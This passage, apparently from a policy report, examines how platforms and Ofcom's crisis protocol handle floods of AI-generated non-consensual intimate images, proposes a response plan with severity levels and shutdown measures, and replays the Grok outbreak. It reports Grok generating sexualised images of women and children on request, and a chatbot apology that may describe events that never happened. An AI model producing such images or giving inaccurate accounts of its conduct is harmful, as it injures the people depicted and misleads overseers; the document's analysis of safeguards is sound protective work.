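That answer is reasonable for a riot, but it depends on companies rarely deciding that they face a crisis. Several groups wanted companies to announce when they activate a protocol, or to submit their reviews. Ofcom refused to require routine submission or publication, because reviews may contain confidential business information and the paperwork would be a burden. Ofcom can ask for a review when it needs one, but everyone else has to trust its expectation that crises, and the mistakes made during them, will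 be rare.

Other critics wanted more precise rules. The think tank Demos proposed that companies respond within eight hours, and several groups asked for severity levels, such as the five in a framework by the fact-checking charity Full Fact. Ofcom said it lacked the evidence to set one deadline for every service, and that severity levels would add complexity and might delay a response.

### Would the protocol cover a flood of fake nudes?

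A flood of non-consensual intimate images (NCII) would probably fall outside Ofcom's protocol. For the protocol to apply, the illegal content must involve terrorism, hate, foreign interference, or harassment, stalking, threats and abuse. Intimate image abuse isn't on this list, and DSIT states that the amendments don't apply to what services do about NCII. Ofcom also left out child sexual abuse, reasoning that it is a persistent problem that needs routine, long-term work.

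A company could try to treat such a flood as harassment, since repeatedly posting altered pictures beneath a woman's photographs may well qualify. It would still have to conclude that the flood posed a serious threat to public safety. Ofcom gives that phrase no special meaning, so someone could argue that it covers abuse that drives thousands of women off a service, but Ofcom's examples involve violence, disorder or terrorism.

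An attack on one person is even harder to count as a crisis, because it endangers her rather than the public. It might qualify if the images also stirred up violence against a group she belongs to. BILETA suggested measurable triggers, such as people using AI to coordinate attacks on victims. Ofcom set no common threshold, and replied that each company should know its usual level of harmful content and judge any increase against that.

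Ofcom's reason for leaving out persistent harms is unconvincing in a case like Grok's. A persistent problem can still surge, as it did on Grok. The British code's main new measure against intimate images is hash matching, which can't catch newly made pictures. Reed Smith reports that Ofcom will consult by the end of 2026 on how platforms should meet a new duty to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, but this duty will help only after somebody has found and reported the picture.

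Ofcom says a generative AI service may need a protocol if it also lets users share content, so a stand-alone image generator may not need one. Companies still have their ordinary duties on illegal content, and they are free to use the protocol for intimate images.

### What other frameworks offer

Two articles of the EU's Digital Services Act deal with crises. Article 36 lets the European Commission require very large platforms and search engines to assess whether they contribute to a serious threat, and to act if they do. The company chooses the measures, which last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more. Article 48 covers voluntary protocols that companies and authorities draw up in advance. Each protocol must set out when it starts, who does what, how long its measures last and how it will protect fundamental rights. Participants must also report publicly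 afterwards, which Ofcom doesn't require. Both articles concern threats to public security or public health, so they fit NCII poorly too.

Under a framework run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, members alert one another to footage produced by attackers or their accomplices and share hashes of it. A company can then block a file that nobody has yet uploaded to its service. Ofcom cites the body as an example of useful cooperation. This approach could help with a single fake that spreads between networks, but not when people keep generating new images.

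The closest guidance comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2024 guidance on generative AI lists abusive synthetic images, including NCII, among the technology's risks, and recommends that organisations set criteria for deactivating a system and procedures for escalating incidents. NIST's separate guidance on cybersecurity incidents, revised in 2025, covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and learning from mistakes. Both are voluntary, and neither specifies which function a company should switch off first when users are generating fake nude images of strangers.

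Recent plans written specifically for AI tend to deal with dangers other than viral abuse. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published a playbook in January 2025 for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Neither fits the Grok outbreak, in which Grok made abusive pictures because users asked for them, without anyone breaking into the system or losing control of it.

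### A model plan

The plan below takes its written protocol, response team, decision log and review from Ofcom, its public reporting from Article 48, and the use of deactivation criteria from NIST. The severity levels, deadlines, order of measures, triggers and expiry times are original to this report. Nobody has tested them, and a company would need to adjust the numbers to its own service.

#### Three levels of severity

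- **Level 1:** Moderators can remove the images as fast as they appear. The company removes them in the ordinary way, gives the victim a single contact and imposes no coarse measure.
- **Level 2:** Images of one person, or images from one function, appear faster than moderators can remove them. The company uses the narrowest measure that will slow them down.
- **Level 3:** Users are copying a method against many people, or the company's own generator has made a sexual image of a child. The company restricts the generator immediately.

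The levels don't depend on the number of views because it is a poor guide to the harm done to one person. Ofcom's concern about complexity is fair, so staff who disagree about the level should act on the higher one and settle the disagreement afterwards. Ofcom allows companies to add stages to their own protocols, so this plan doesn't conflict with the British code.

#### Who may act, and how fast

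An on-call safety manager should be able to act without permission within 30 minutes of a credible alarm, using any measure short of closing the whole service. A second senior person from outside the product team should then confirm or reverse the decision within four hours. The measure stays in force in the meantime.

Staff responsible for growth or revenue can advise but not veto, because an outbreak can bring in traffic.

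Someone must always be on duty. A week has 168 hours, so this takes at least five people working 40 hours each, about twice the reported size of Grok's safety team for most of 2025.

#### The ladder of measures

The table runs from narrow measures to broad ones.

| Trigger | Measure | Main cost | Check | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of reports, or a phrase tied to the images starts trending | Hold suspicious posts out of recommendations and trends | Lawful posts lose reach | Review 100 held posts within two hours | 24 hours |
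| Abusive images appear in searches for a name with sexual terms | Block the name with those terms | Some searches for news fail | Try every search tab and common spellings | 48 hours |
| Abusive images also appear in searches for the name alone | Block the whole name | Fans, customers and namesakes get no results | Ask the victim, and sample the blocked searches | 24 hours |
| Many accounts alter one person's photographs | Cap the generated images per photograph and beneath each post | Some harmless jokes hit the cap | Compare the number per post before and after | 48 hours |
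| Abusive generated images appear beneath other people's posts | Stop the generator from posting images publicly | Users lose harmless public pictures | Request an image from a new account | 72 hours |
| Photo editing produces sexual images of real people faster than moderators can act, or one of a child | Turn off photo editing in the generator | Users lose photo repair and new backgrounds | Send test requests through every entrance within an hour | 7 days |
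| Abuse continues without photo editing, or staff can't tell how users are making the images | Turn off all image generation | Users lose every harmless picture | Repeat the test at every entrance daily | 72 hours |
| Engineers can't turn off images separately | Close the whole service | Users also lose text, translation and code | Confirm that no entrance responds | 24 hours |

Staff should choose the narrowest measure that covers every known route to the images. They may choose a broader one, but must write down why. Good reasons are that the generator has made a sexual image of a child, that nobody knows which function is producing the images, or that engineers would need a day to build the narrower measure. Fear of bad publicity is not a good enough reason. Testers should use photographs of consenting adults, because making sexual test images of children would be a crime.

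The ladder leaves out X's paywall and geoblock because both let some users keep making the images. A company may still need a geoblock to obey a local law, but it shouldn't count the geoblock as protection for the victim.

#### Closing every entrance

The company needs a list of every way to reach the generator, including any access sold to developers. For each one, the list should name an engineer who can shut it off and a test that shows whether it is off. No team should be able to launch a new way to reach the generator before adding it to the list.

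Staff should rehearse on the live service twice a year, at a quiet hour, and time how long they take to close every route. A failed rehearsal interrupts the service for a few minutes, while the same failure during an outbreak could leave a route open for weeks.

#### Making measures expire

The software setting that starts a measure should include an expiry time, so that the measure ends automatically unless a manager renews it based on a fresh sample. A block on a whole name would then need 89 renewals to last the 90 days that Ofcom allows a protocol to run. Most managers would ask whether a narrower rule was ready before approving that many.

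For measures against sexual images of children, the expiry time should only trigger a review.

#### Telling the victim and the public

At level 2, someone should try to reach the person depicted within two hours. She should have a say in whether the company blocks her name, but the company shouldn't wait for her reply before restricting a generator.

At level 3 there may be thousands of victims. The company can send a private notice to every account whose photographs its generator altered, with a button to hide the altered images immediately. The notice should not display the images, since some people won't want to see them. The company can send these notices only if it has recorded which photograph each image came from, and they won't reach victims whose pictures somebody else uploaded.

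Staff should also write public notices in advance. One respondent to Ofcom's consultation cited advice to issue a statement within 15 minutes of a crisis. This is sensible for a feature shutdown, which users will notice at once. The notice should state what is off, when the measure expires and how to get help. If the company blocks searches for a little-known woman's name, it should show only its neutral search notice and make no announcement.

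#### Keeping a log and letting an outsider read it

The log should record the alarm, the evidence, the measures that staff considered and rejected, every renewal, and any contact from police or governments. Within 30 days of lifting the last measure, an outside reviewer should read the log and publish a summary. The summary should cover how long each measure lasted, roughly how much harmless use it stopped, and whether a narrower measure would have been enough.

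The reviewer can leave out confidential details, which deals with Ofcom's main worry about publication. Making the reviewer independent is harder, because the company pays the fee and controls the log. The contract should at least let the reviewer publish without the company's approval and report any missing records.

### Replaying the Grok outbreak

The Grok outbreak is a good test case for the plan because journalists, researchers and regulators recorded when most of the warnings arrived. The table assumes X had adopted the plan before 29 December 2025.

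| Date | What X could have known | What the plan would have required | What X did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December | Grok's account had apologised the day before for sexualised images of two girls | Check the images, turn off photo editing and postpone the new editing function | Launched the function |
| 31 December–1 January | Image requests had jumped, and a sample would have shown people undressing women | Test that editing was off at every entrance | Imposed no known restriction |
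| 3 January | Malaysia's regulator had sent a formal notice | Log the notice and reply with test results | Musk warned users who made illegal content |
| 5–6 January | The outbreak was almost a week old | Review the shutdown, with a decision from outside the product team | Head of product announced record engagement |
| 8–9 January | Malaysia had sent a second notice | Keep editing off for subscribers as well | Put image generation by Grok's account behind a paywall |
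| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom had opened an investigation | Review the shutdown again and publish an update | Kept the paywall |
| 14–15 January | Grok still complied with most of Reuters' abusive requests | Keep editing off until tests succeeded at every entrance | Announced the rule on revealing clothes and a geoblock |

Under the plan, one confirmed sexual image of a child is enough to turn off editing. X could therefore have acted on 29 December, when it couldn't have known that the practice would soon produce hundreds of thousands of sexualised images a day. The chatbot's apology alone didn't prove that such an image existed, because a chatbot can apologise for something that never happened, but X could have looked at the pictures.

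If staff missed this warning, an alarm set at three times the normal posting rate would still have gone off. Grok's account published about 1,400 images an hour in the nine days before Musk's posts, and averaged about 20,000 an hour during the surge. The surge could have been a harmless fad, so someone would have had to look at a sample. Even if only one image in ten was abusive, a random sample of 100 would have contained no abusive images only about once in 38,000 tries. Half an hour's work would therefore have shown X whether the fad was harmless.

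If X had turned off image editing on the evening of 1 January, it would have acted a week before the paywall. Grok posted an estimated average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, or about 1.4 million in a week. The plan would have prevented fewer than that, because some were generated from text alone and some showed women who had consented. Some users would also have gone to other generators.

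The disruption would have been considerable. Grok still complied with most of Reuters' requests in late January, so X would have had to keep photo editing off for at least a month. During that time, anyone restoring an old family photograph would have had to use another service.

The replay also makes the plan look better than it is, because anyone who writes triggers after an outbreak knows which ones would have worked. Other incidents are a slightly fairer test. In January 2024, the plan would have kept "Taylor Swift AI" out of X's trends and blocked searches combining her name with sexual terms about two days before X blocked searches for her name. It would not have triggered a shutdown of Meta's Instagram tagging function in July 2026, because the complaints were about consent rather than a flood of abusive images. Meta was still right to withdraw the function, so a company also needs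 a way to stop a bad launch when there is no emergency.

A response plan can't stop an owner who wants to override it. An on-call manager could have turned off editing on the first evening of the surge, and Musk could have ordered it turned back on within the hour. The log would at least have recorded who reversed the shutdown and why.

### Objections to standing emergency powers

#### Censorship could become routine

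Once a company has built and rehearsed an emergency switch, it will find the switch easier to use a second time. Even if the next outbreak is milder, staff who acted last time will fear criticism if they hold back. A series of short restrictions, each of which seemed reasonable on its own, can then harm lawful speech.

The plan should list the harms it covers, such as non-consensual intimate images and sexual images of children, and exclude material that is merely false, offensive or embarrassing to the company. Only the board should be able to add to the list, and it should do so publicly. The company should also publish how often it used each measure, and tighten the conditions for using a measure if reviewers repeatedly find that a narrower one would have been enough.

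These rules make misuse visible but don't prevent it. A board can still expand the list, and managers can renew a measure for poor reasons. A rise in the number of uses is also hard to interpret, since it could mean more AI-generated abuse or less restraint in using the measures.

#### Governments could ask for the switch

A company that can make one person unsearchable within half an hour can no longer tell a government that this is technically impossible. An official could ask it to block searches for a journalist or an opposition politician and claim that this protects them from fakes. Ofcom's police line is only for sending information, but a company may find it hard to ignore a police officer who says a particular post is dangerous.

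Under the plan, an official's warning can prompt staff to look at evidence but can't replace the trigger. Staff log every request with the official's name and the legal basis, and the company publishes the totals. Once the company has reached the person named in a name block, the block needs her agreement, which makes it harder to use against a critic.

This protection is weakest where governments are most likely to abuse the switch. Some governments can forbid a company to disclose their requests, and a log is a weak defense against a government that can block the entire service. The company can refuse a request, but if the government then blocks the service, all users in that country lose it. The company could also choose not to build name blocks at all, which would remove one target for pressure but also a quick way to protect victims.

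#### A switch could excuse an unsafe launch

Turning the function off can't undo the first pictures, and if the filters don't work, the company finds out only after victims have been harmed. This is a reason not to launch early, even though managers may argue that any harm will be brief because the company can always shut the function down.

The company should therefore require separate tests before a launch of whether the filters refuse abusive requests and whether the switch works. Passing the second should never make up for failing the first. If staff have to use an emergency measure within 90 days of a launch, the outside reviewer should examine the decision to launch as well as the response.

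The weakness is that the same company sets the pass mark and chooses the test requests. A team under pressure can write an easy test, and the reviewer will see it only after people have been harmed. Regulators can check earlier where the law requires a risk assessment before launch, but the European case about X's assessment of Grok was still open eleven months after the outbreak.
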